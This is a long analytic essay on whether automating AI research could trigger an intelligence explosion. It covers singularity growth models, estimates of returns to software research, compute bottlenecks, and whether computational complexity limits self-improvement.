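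Feedback from outside the laboratory could keep self-improvement going, because better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic feedback with feedback between different fields of research. In a simulation fitted to recent trends, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. The model is simple, though, and real factories would have to make the new chips.

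### Growth between exponential and infinite

The roboticist Hans Moravec found that growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity, contrary to what the equation with A^m suggests. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), he modelled computers that help to discover the knowledge used to build faster computers. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, which produced a singularity. He thought this too optimistic and tried weaker assumptions. The model still produced a singularity when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, but not when the two grew in proportion.

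Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked at the territory in between. Any exponent above 1 gives a singularity, but the date can be very distant. With an exponent of 1.01 and a suitable unit of time, it comes at time 100. He also tried

dx/dt = x × (1 + log x)

This grows as an exponential of an exponential, faster than any ordinary exponential, but it remains finite at every date.

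Whether a curve has a singularity is a poor guide to how fast it grows. If both curves start at 1, the one with the exponent of 1.01, which has a singularity, rises 21-fold by time 3, hardly more than an ordinary exponential. The curve without a singularity rises about 190-million-fold in the same time.

Ord gives the general rule. If the rate of improvement is f(A), a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity, provided the total is finite. For f(A) = A × log(A), the total is infinite, so there is no singularity. Ord thinks this form is plausible if A counts AI researchers and each is slightly more productive when there are more colleagues to learn from. But it holds only under narrow conditions, since a little duplicated research (stepping on toes) or depletion of the easier ideas (fishing out) would push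 growth back below it.

### Generation time

Including the time each improvement takes in the model produces a much wider gap. In the equations so far, better AI starts to improve itself at once. In reality, people or AI must design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that it largely determines whether a singularity is possible.

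He compares the process to a microphone placed near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second. An AI's ability would also rise in steps, but each step might last for months.

Let A_n be the AI's ability after n trips round the loop, and T_n the time the nth trip takes. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, then only finitely many can happen before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date however large the gains are. A singularity needs infinitely many trips in a finite time. Ord's Singularity Theorem states that one occurs if and only if two things are true:

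- the generation times shrink fast enough for their sum, T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + …, to be finite (the "Zeno condition")
- the gains add up to more than any finite amount (the "boundlessness condition")

Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on satisfy the Zeno condition because they add up to 1, while times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fail it because their sum eventually passes any number. The boundlessness condition doesn't require the gains to grow. Adding 1 in every generation is enough, and so is adding 1/n in the nth. Good's critics could accept the theorem and still expect self-improvement to fade. If each machine adds half as much as the last, the total gain is finite and the boundlessness condition fails.

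Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four trips, in just over two units of time, but there is no singularity. In the second, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. This process does have a singularity, but its first million trips take more than 13 units of time and raise A by only about 14. The theorem is correct, but whether a process meets its conditions is almost no guide to how dangerous that process would be over any period people care about.

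A rising growth rate does not guarantee a singularity either. If an AI's ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, Ord's formula for this case gives a rise of about 1,300-fold in a year, but the process would never reach a singularity.

Developers can shorten the generation time by making software more efficient. If it becomes eight times as efficient, a company can train an equally strong model in an eighth of the time, cutting a three-month training run to 11 days. Forethought models this as a trade-off, because efficiency gains used to speed up training can't also make the next model stronger. Ord doubts that the generation time can get close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. Rewriting the code that surrounds a model,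 such as its instructions and tools, can take seconds, but an AI that changed only this code would probably soon run out of useful changes.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) built an early model of an explosion driven by shorter and shorter cycles. The model starts when machines can do as much computer science as all human computer scientists combined. When he wrote, the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that doubling the number of computer scientists, human or artificial, would make it halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then make it possible to run more artificial scientists.

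If c is the size of the community, measured in multiples of its original size, his assumptions give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Here A is a constant set by the four-year halving time, and R is annual spending on AI, scaled so that R = 1 buys the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. Because c appears squared, the growth exponent is effectively 2, and c reaches infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff put this "infinity point" 4.62 years away for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so cutting the budget to a hundredth made the wait less than five times as long.

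He did not expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations stop being valid near that point. He thought the research community could still grow at least 100-fold during the 11 years of his middle case.

Ord uses a simpler version with a first cycle of two years. AI researchers double the speed of computers in 24 months. They now run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes 12 months, the one after that takes 6, and so on. The total is

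24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 48 months

Suppose that no cycle can take less than one month. The first five cycles still take 46.5 months, but the sixth takes a month instead of three weeks. There is no longer a singularity, because only finitely many cycles can happen before any given date. But 20 doublings, a million-fold gain, take 46.5 + 15 = 61.5 months, little more than a year longer than without the floor. They take 93 months with a three-month floor and 21 years with a one-year floor.

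Proving that a singularity is impossible therefore hardly lowers the chance of a very fast rise. To lower it much, someone would have to show that cycles cannot get much shorter than they are now, or that the gain from each cycle soon shrinks. There are good reasons to expect the gain to shrink somewhat. Ord points out that faster chips have required ever more researchers and money, a factor the simple version leaves out.

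Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists several authors who fitted the history of world population to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. They considered the fit good until about 1970, when population growth fell away from the curve. Rejecting the curve because population cannot become infinite would have meant missing the long acceleration before then. Such fits deserve some caution, since Hanson found that a few successive exponentials matched the record of world economic output better than a hyperbola did. Sandberg concludes that people should judge a growth model by how well it fits past and present growth, and treat its singularity as the point where some other factor must take over.

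### The phases of an explosion

Ord combines a minimum generation time with a limit on ability to describe how an intelligence explosion might go. At first, human researchers drive progress and AI ability grows exponentially. As AI does more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine speed, and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than before, provided each generation still improves on the last by about the same percentage. Finally, the gains shrink as the AI approaches the limit, and its ability levels off.

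In this account, true acceleration ends when the generation time reaches its floor, which might happen long before the system reaches its ceiling. Most of the total gain could come afterwards, during exponential growth. Someone who measured progress at that stage would find a constant growth rate, even though others would call it an explosion.

In July 2026 Ord told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, with the emphasis on "probably". But he points out at the end of his paper that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

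### Choosing a scale

All these models treat ability as a single number, and the shape of its growth depends on the measure chosen. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of the odds of winning, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds themselves. Neither scale is wrong, so a claim that AI progress is accelerating means little without a stated measure.

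Ord shows that a singularity is less sensitive to this choice of measure. If a quantity reaches infinity at some date, its logarithm does so at the same date. But some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. An AI that never makes a mistake on some kind of task has an infinite average time between failures, but this only means that its reliability has reached 100%. METR's time horizon could likewise become infinite because an AI had mastered every task of the kind METR tests, even if the AI still lacked creativity or learned slowly from experience.

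Efficiency is a better choice for modelling the feedback loop because it has a natural unit, the factor by which the compute needed for a given result has fallen. But unlimited effective compute might not make an AI good at everything. Ord thinks performance might level off on tasks whose results a computer cannot check. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. In their model, the narrow abilities can accelerate alone because the loop needs only them. An AI could then be far better than any human at making software efficient but much weaker at the persuasion and planning it would need to take control of anything.

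### The older case for smooth growth

*Why AI may not foom*, posted on LessWrong in 2012, is the best-developed early argument that self-improvement would be gradual. It proposes that an AI's software improves at a rate proportional to its quality, so growth is exponential and m is 1. Exponential growth can be slow, as it is in a savings account, so whether people could manage it depends on the doubling time.

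The post's estimate assumed that in 2080 an AI matched the combined ability of all the world's AI researchers. It measured software quality in years of research since 2000, so the AI started with a quality of 80. The AI would do one year's worth of the community's research each year, so its quality would rise by 1/80, or about 1.3%, in the first year. The post gave a doubling time of around 58 years, though the exact figure is nearer 55. An AI improving that slowly would be no more alarming than the human researchers it had matched.

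The post's estimate is weak because it counts quality in years of research, which makes every year's contribution equal by definition, so the 80th year can add only an eightieth of the total. Measured by efficiency, recent years have contributed far more than early ones. If software doubles in efficiency every six months, it quadruples in a year, and the latest year accounts for three-quarters of all the efficiency so far. An AI that matched the whole research community would then start with a doubling time of about six months, less than a hundredth of the post's figure. If we keep the assumption of exponential growth, the AI would become a million times more efficient in 10 years, as in the third row of the table above.

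That correction somewhat overstates the case for an explosion. Human researchers achieved the six-month doubling with rapidly growing staff and compute, while an AI limited to a fixed stock of chips would itself have to supply all the growth in research effort. Whether it could depends on whether r is above 1.

*Why AI may not foom* derives the same test differently. Its model sorts all possible improvements from the best value to the worst, then divides them into tiers that each double the quality of the software. Every time the AI completes a tier, it works twice as fast. If each tier is exactly twice as hard as the last, the doubling time stays constant. Growth slows if the difficulty more than doubles and accelerates if it less than doubles. In Jones's terms, with no stepping on toes, each tier is 2^β times as hard as the last, so the dividing line is at β = 1, where r is also 1.

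The post gave some reasons to expect the difficulty to rise quickly. If intelligence depends on many different components, improving one of them does little for the whole. Compilers, which translate code into instructions for a chip, must handle many kinds of program, and three decades of compiler research up to 2001 made typical programs only 3 to 8 times as fast. AI software has improved much more quickly, so compilers are a poor guide to its pace. But they show that a field can employ capable researchers for decades and still progress slowly, because the difficulty of its tiers rises faster than its researchers' ability.

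## Measuring the returns to research and the compute bottleneck

If AI took over all AI research, AI progress would keep accelerating only if r, the returns to software research, were above 1. Nobody has seen a laboratory run without human researchers, so every estimate of r comes from years when people did the research. To estimate r, researchers take a period in which software efficiency and research effort both grew steadily, then divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. If a field's software doubled in efficiency three times while its research effort doubled twice, r was 1.5.

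Both growth rates are hard to measure. Many estimates use the number of papers in a field as a proxy for research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that this misses ideas that came from neighbouring fields or passed from universities to companies. A bigger problem is that laboratories had more computing power for experiments every year, so some of the progress these estimates attribute to researchers was due to the additional computing power.

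### Forethought's path from 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought began with computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, because it had the best available data. Epoch AI had found that each time the number of researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times. Forethought then adjusted this figure in five ways to estimate r for fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips.

The estimate of 1.4 for r counts only reductions in the compute needed for training. A laboratory could instead use the saved compute to train a more capable model, and one better AI researcher may be worth more than two copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that a doubling of training efficiency, used this way, was worth 1.7 doublings in the number of AI researchers. Studies of human productivity suggested 2.5 doublings. Forethought chose 2, which raised r to 2.8.

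Developers also improve models after the main stage of training, through fine-tuning, better prompts and code that lets a model use tools. Forethought multiplied its estimate by 1.45 to account for these improvements, which raised it to 4.

The other three adjustments lower the estimate. Human researchers had more compute for experiments each year, but AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would not. Forethought lowered r only to 3 to account for this, because the most important experiments are nearly as large as the leading models. Those models grew along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments that laboratories could run never increased much.

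Growing computing power also let researchers try algorithms that work only at large scale, and make the easy discoveries at each new size. With fixed hardware, there would be no new sizes to explore. To judge how much this matters, Forethought compared two measurements of progress on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI, which tracked the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months. Multiplying 3 by 9/16, the ratio of the two doubling times, gives 1.7.

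Finally, returns should worsen as software approaches its effective limit. Forethought assumed the limit was ten orders of magnitude away and that r would fall linearly to zero, by 0.17 per order of magnitude. It allowed for three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which lowered r by another 0.5, to 1.2.

Only the initial 1.4 and the two ImageNet doubling times are measurements, and all three come from image recognition. The other inputs are informed guesses, and the final r depends on them. Changing the estimate for the value of greater capability from 2 to 1.7, with everything else unchanged, gives a final r of 1.0, while changing it to 2.5 gives 1.5. Without the two upward adjustments, the final r would be only 0.4.

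Forethought therefore gave r a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that it is above 1. At the central value of 1.2, with Forethought's median inputs, each doubling of efficiency would take about 3% less time than the last, so the pace would be only about 40% faster after ten doublings.

### The case for r above 1, and retraining

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the original argument in a March 2025 Forethought paper on whether automation would cause a software intelligence explosion. They compared how fast software had improved in several fields with how fast research inputs had grown, and concluded that r could well be above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their range as 1 to 4.

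They also considered the time it takes to retrain a model. A laboratory would have to give up some of its efficiency gains to keep training runs short enough. In a rough calculation, if each doubling takes 3% less time than the last, training runs must also become 3% shorter to keep up. That uses only about 5% of each doubling and slows progress by about the same amount.

Keeping up with the initial jump would use up more of the gains in efficiency. If automation made software progress eight times as fast, training runs would have to become one-eighth as long, which would take three doublings of efficiency. Retraining is therefore more likely to delay acceleration than to prevent it, unless training runs have a minimum length that no gain in efficiency can reduce.

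### Newer estimates

The most recent estimate is Tadepalli's, from October 2026. It focuses on how efficiently models run, because this determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. One of its main sources is the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Tadepalli combined four estimates and found that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07.

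The table compares this with other estimates, including one that Ege Erdil and colleagues made from computer chess in 2024.

| Source | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
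| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Four of the five central values are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The estimates also share data and authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says the data are limited but suggest that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion. A fairer reading is that r is near 1 and could be above or below it.

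Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, the low estimate gives an r of 0.4 and the high one gives 2.1. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of cases with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

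Tadepalli's model also requires the share of research tasks that AI can do to grow quickly enough, because otherwise the tasks left to people hold up everything else. Greater capability cannot make up for slow efficiency growth, because the same chips would have to cover more tasks. Tadepalli estimated the growth of AI's share of tasks from METR's time horizons and found it more than fast enough. This estimate assumes that laboratory work resembles METR's tasks. It is probably too favourable, because AI does worse at judgement than at those tasks.

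Both requirements held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs were chosen to span the published evidence and the data are too poor to support a precise estimate. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments.

All these estimates also assume, perhaps wrongly, that a huge AI workforce would duplicate its work about as much as growing human teams did. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts more friction and repetition as laboratories add agents and compute. Laboratories' staff doubled or tripled each year in the period used for Tadepalli's estimate, while automation might multiply research labour by hundreds almost at once. But copies of an AI could share what they learn more completely than people can. Data from human teams cannot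 show which effect would be larger.

### Ideas need experiments, and experiments need chips

The strongest technical reason to doubt a software intelligence explosion is that someone has to test each idea for improving AI, usually by training a model, and that takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If a million AIs doing research had to share the chips that a thousand people use now, each would get a thousandth as much compute for experiments.

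How much this would slow them down depends on how well extra thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. If a company responds by using twice as much compute per researcher, the elasticity is 1. If it uses four times as much, the elasticity is 2, and if it uses the same amount as before, the elasticity is 0.

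The next table shows how total research effort changes as labour grows and compute stays fixed. Labour and compute start out equally important, and research effort starts at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | 250,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is 0.5, research effort can never more than double, however many AI researchers there are, but it has no ceiling if the elasticity is 1 or higher. Forethought's model assumes an elasticity of exactly 1.

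Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute from 2014 to 2024, though most of the companies were founded after 2014. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

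The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute depends on how research is assumed to use compute. Treating compute as a single input gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that compute per employee rises about sixfold when pay doubles relative to the price of compute. At that value, AI researchers could largely work around a shortage of chips. Assuming that research depends on experiments nearly as large as the leading models gives −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at an elasticity near zero AI researchers could hardly work around a shortage at all.

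The answers differ because, relative to staff, computation became much cheaper, but the leading models grew so quickly that experiments close to their size became more expensive. Companies bought far more computation per employee, as they would if computation and staff were easy to substitute for each other. But they did not replace the large experiments with more researchers.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The simpler one has better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of the leading models should not have changed the result, and it did.

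Both results rest on data with a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went to experiments implies a ratio of research to training compute about 27 times as high, though the two figures may define research differently. A constant error in this ratio would not affect the elasticity, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, especially the one for large experiments.

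The main question is therefore whether AI researchers would need experiments close to the size of the leading models. Whitfill and Wu allow for people learning from smaller experiments, but they assume that people's skill at doing so stays the same. In *TasteVal*, however, AI models were quickly getting better at using experimental compute efficiently. Its problems were much smaller than designing a leading model, so the result shows only that the compute bottleneck could ease.

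An elasticity below 1 also might not stop an explosion early. In Whitfill and Wu's model, it prevents unlimited acceleration unless ideas become so much easier to find that even a fixed human staff would cause an explosion. But with the table's equal weights, the ceiling on research effort is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. At 0.9, software might improve enormously before the shortage of chips slowed it much.

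Better algorithms might also need larger models to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest models than for small ones. If so, AI with a fixed stock of chips might discover algorithms that nobody had the hardware to use. But progress might also have been faster for large models because developers expected to build them and looked for algorithms that suited them. In that case, developers might find just as many algorithms that suit a fixed amount of hardware once they had a reason to look.

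According to Forethought, the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, that gain equals about two years of ordinary progress. Such a jump would be very noticeable, but it would leave AI far short of what it would need to take control of the reachable universe within a human lifetime.

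### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index to test the current feedback from AI capability to research productivity. They assumed that efficiency and research effort both grow about threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. From past models they estimated that multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. On these figures, each extra point must make research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating on its own.

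Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive. In early 2025 the benefit was not clearly above zero, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since then, so productivity rose by about 9% per point. That is roughly 60% of what the feedback requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

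Anthropic's staff have since reported a twelvefold gain. A rise from fourfold to twelvefold would meet the 15% threshold if the newer models scored less than about eight points above the earlier ones. But self-reported gains are weak evidence about a whole laboratory's productivity.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, his estimate would mean a gain of only 1.5% to 3% a point, or 27% to 60% over the 16 points. Such a small gain is hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress, but it is compatible with the low end of METR's range.

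Naam also argues that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. One objection is that this argument depends on the choice of axes. Each extra point on Epoch's index takes about 17% more effective compute, so a graph of the score against compute flattens. If capability is instead defined as the exponential of the score, the same data show it rising as the 6.5th power of compute, which looks like sharply increasing returns. Neither graph shows whether AI progress will accelerate. The strength of the whole feedback loop is the same on either scale, so the objection does not apply to a calculation like the one Cunningham and colleagues made.

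In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects automation to compress so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He bases this partly on how quickly AI has improved in fields where a computer can check the answers. Even if he is right, r could be below 1, because a large enough jump when AI takes over the research could produce a year of extraordinary progress before the pace began to slow.

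### When the supply of chips can grow

Most of these estimates hold the number of chips fixed, which makes sense for an intelligence explosion that lasts a year or two. Over 40 years, better AI could also increase the supply of chips, in ways that differ mainly in how fast they work.

Better chip designs could ease the compute bottleneck soonest. AI could design chips that do more calculation for the same cost, and existing factories could make many of them, so each improvement might take a year or two to arrive. Building more factories is slower, because each one takes years and needs some of the most complex machines in the world. The rest of industry, which supplies the power stations, materials and machine tools, would grow slowest. AI and robots might eventually do most of that work too, so industry could grow without waiting for more human workers.

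Income from better AI links these processes to software, because it can pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues' model adds the effect through software to the effect through money, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. Their figure of 9% a point implies a software effect of about 0.6, so spending on chips and data would have to contribute more than about 0.4 for progress to accelerate. They have not yet estimated that contribution.

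A growing supply of chips matters even if progress never accelerates. In the model where AI does all the research and needs chips only to run, software eventually grows r/(1 − r) times as fast as computing power. If r is 0.5, the two grow at the same rate, and if r is 0.8, software grows four times as fast.

Suppose the world's computing power doubled every five years, compared with about every seven months now. After 40 years it would be 256 times as large. With r at 0.5, effective compute would be about 65,000 times as large, and with r at 0.8 about a trillion times, provided software did not reach its effective limit first. This growth is steady, so it does not meet the acceleration condition, and it would give people decades to respond. But an r below 1 does not rule out AI far more capable than today's within a lifetime.

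Chip production cannot keep growing at its present rate unless the economy also starts to grow much faster. At 3.3-fold a year, the stock of AI chips would grow a hundredfold in under four years, and companies would soon have trouble paying for the chips. Local opposition is already an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

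AI might speed up economic growth and advances in chipmaking technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), estimate that total research effort, human and AI, would grow about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, a scenario they call conservative. Much of that effort could go into chips and robots. But building factories and running physical tests would still take time, so chip production would speed up far less than research effort grew.

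If AI research is automated, most reasonable views of the evidence put the chance of meeting the acceleration condition between about 35% and 85%. A sceptic might give software alone a 20% chance of accelerating once AI does all the research and, if it doesn't, give the slower processes a 20% chance of making up for it within 40 years, for a total of 36%. Someone who accepts Forethought's 60% for software and also gives the slower processes a 60% chance would reach 84%.

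### What would raise or lower the estimate

Better evidence could narrow this range within a few years. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, lists observations that would raise its author's estimate of r. One of the strongest would be software progress that kept accelerating after growth in the chip supply slowed, because extra research labour would then have to be the cause.

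If universities, or Chinese laboratories short of hardware, keep making important algorithmic discoveries, experiments probably need less compute than sceptics think. Methods developed on small models that also work on the largest ones would be further evidence of this. If nearly all major advances came from the companies with the most chips, that would be a reason to lower the estimate of r.

OpenAI may already have the data for an informative test of the returns to labour. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If its algorithms improved only slightly faster despite so much extra AI labour, the returns are probably low. If progress sped up a lot, that would suggest high returns, provided that other inputs had not grown much too.

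A controlled experiment would be more convincing. A company could randomly give its teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive with human labour but cheaper with AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

The LessWrong post's author expected fairly decisive evidence by 2030. A commenter replied that an explosion may depend on a mental ability that AI could eventually expand but people cannot, such as learning from far fewer experiments. In that case, data on human researchers would be little help in predicting the later stages, and even if one generation of AI failed to set off an explosion, the next might succeed. The author agreed about the later stages but expected early AI researchers to resemble a large human workforce.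 On that view, low returns in the next few years would still be a good reason to lower the estimate.

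## Testing whether the limits of algorithms prevent rapid self-improvement

Estimates of r assume that future research will go roughly as past research did. An older reason to doubt an intelligence explosion is mathematical. Computer scientists have good reason to think that many common problems have no fast algorithm, in which case even an extremely intelligent AI could not find one. If an AI had to solve such problems to improve its own software, it might soon run out of improvements.

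### Polynomial time, P and NP

Suppose a delivery van has to leave its depot, visit 20 addresses and return by the shortest route. This is an example of the travelling salesman problem. There are about 1.2 billion billion possible routes, counting a route and its reverse as one, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need 39 years to check them all. With 25 addresses it would need about 250 million years.

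Cleverer methods avoid checking most of the routes. One from the 1960s takes roughly n² × 2^n steps for n addresses, so a computer running a billion steps per second can solve 25 addresses in about 20 seconds. But each extra address still more than doubles the work, and 60 addresses would take about 130,000 years.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n, such as n² or n³. If a method for the van's problem took n³ steps, 60 addresses would need only 216,000 steps, which a computer could do in less than a thousandth of a second. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for this problem.

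The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. "Is there a route shorter than 200 kilometres?" belongs to NP, since checking a proposed route only requires adding up its distances. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives Sudoku as another example, because solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a finished grid takes seconds. The van's problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for everything in NP.

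Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has published a proof. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%.

### The argument of 2010 and 2011

On LessWrong in 2010 and 2011, one commenter argued that these limits made a rapid explosion much less likely. Most stories of an AI taking off within days depend on software improvements, since an AI can rewrite its code in seconds but has to wait for new chips. The commenter pointed out that several tasks in making a computer more efficient are NP-hard. Chip layout involves versions of the van's problem, because a designer wants short connections between many components.

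Memory allocation involves another NP-hard problem, graph colouring. A processor has a small number of very fast storage slots, and two values that a program needs at the same moment cannot share one. These conflicts can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each value and a line between any two values that clash. Each colour stands for a slot, so points joined by a line must have different colours. The problem is to find the smallest number of colours that works, which is also the smallest number of slots the program needs.

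Other basic tasks are easy, but their existing algorithms leave little room for improvement. The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both. Euclid's method, which is over 2,000 years old, finds it for 1,071 and 462 in three divisions (the answer is 21). Any method must read all the digits, and the best ones for very large numbers do not take much longer than that. The commenter also gave linear programming as an example, but admitted that its case was more complicated. Linear programming means choosing the best mix of quantities within limits, such as how many loaves and cakes a bakery should make with the flour and oven time it has.

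An AI would therefore find little to gain on either kind of problem. Accepting approximate answers might not help, because for some problems, especially in graph theory, researchers have proved that getting close to the best answer is as hard as finding it. An AI might spend thousands of hours on factoring large numbers and produce only a difficult proof that the known methods are about the best possible. To keep improving, it would need better hardware, which requires factories and people willing to run them. Designing that hardware would involve more NP-hard problems.

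The commenter said the argument was not conclusive. It required P to differ from NP "in a strong sense", because an NP-hard problem might still have a usable algorithm that is only slightly slower than polynomial. The commenter also listed several other ways the argument could fail, and suspected that they were biased towards finding their own field relevant.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, is the most thorough reply. It reconstructs this kind of argument as a chain of premises: most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse, agents can solve only small cases of such tasks, the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals, this earns it only slightly greater rewards, and the long-term effects are small. Gwern considers every premise questionable or false.

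### Worst cases and ordinary cases

NP-hardness is about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance of the van's problem, but one might still solve nearly all the instances anyone cares about. Real addresses lie along roads and cluster in towns, and an algorithm can use such patterns. Participants in the LessWrong discussion made this point, and the commenter accepted it as a possible weakness.

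In practice, programs have solved large instances of NP-hard problems. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that researchers have found provably shortest tours of up to 85,900 cities, although a 1960s method would need more than 10^25,000 steps for a problem of that size. Programs also do well at satisfiability, another NP-hard problem, which involves setting many on-off switches to obey a long list of rules. One planning program solved a satellite-scheduling problem with nearly 20 million switches and 70 million rules in 14.5 seconds.

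AI is now improving on older software for such problems. MIPLIB is a public library of difficult optimisation problems, many from industry, of a type that is NP-hard in general. According to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra proved which solutions were best for three open problems in the library, taking 11 to 34 minutes for each. In 2019, conventional software had taken 11 hours to find one of these solutions, without proving it was best. The AI proved that in 20 minutes.

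Protein folding is a particularly good test because critics of the intelligence explosion chose it. The LessWrong commenter gave it as a task an AI would need to do and might find intractable, since most mathematical models of folding are NP-hard. Ramez Naam used molecular modelling in the same way in an essay that Gwern quotes. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. It didn't need a fast method for every possible chain of amino acids, because evolution has mostly kept proteins that fold reliably and AlphaFold could learn from thousands of known structures.

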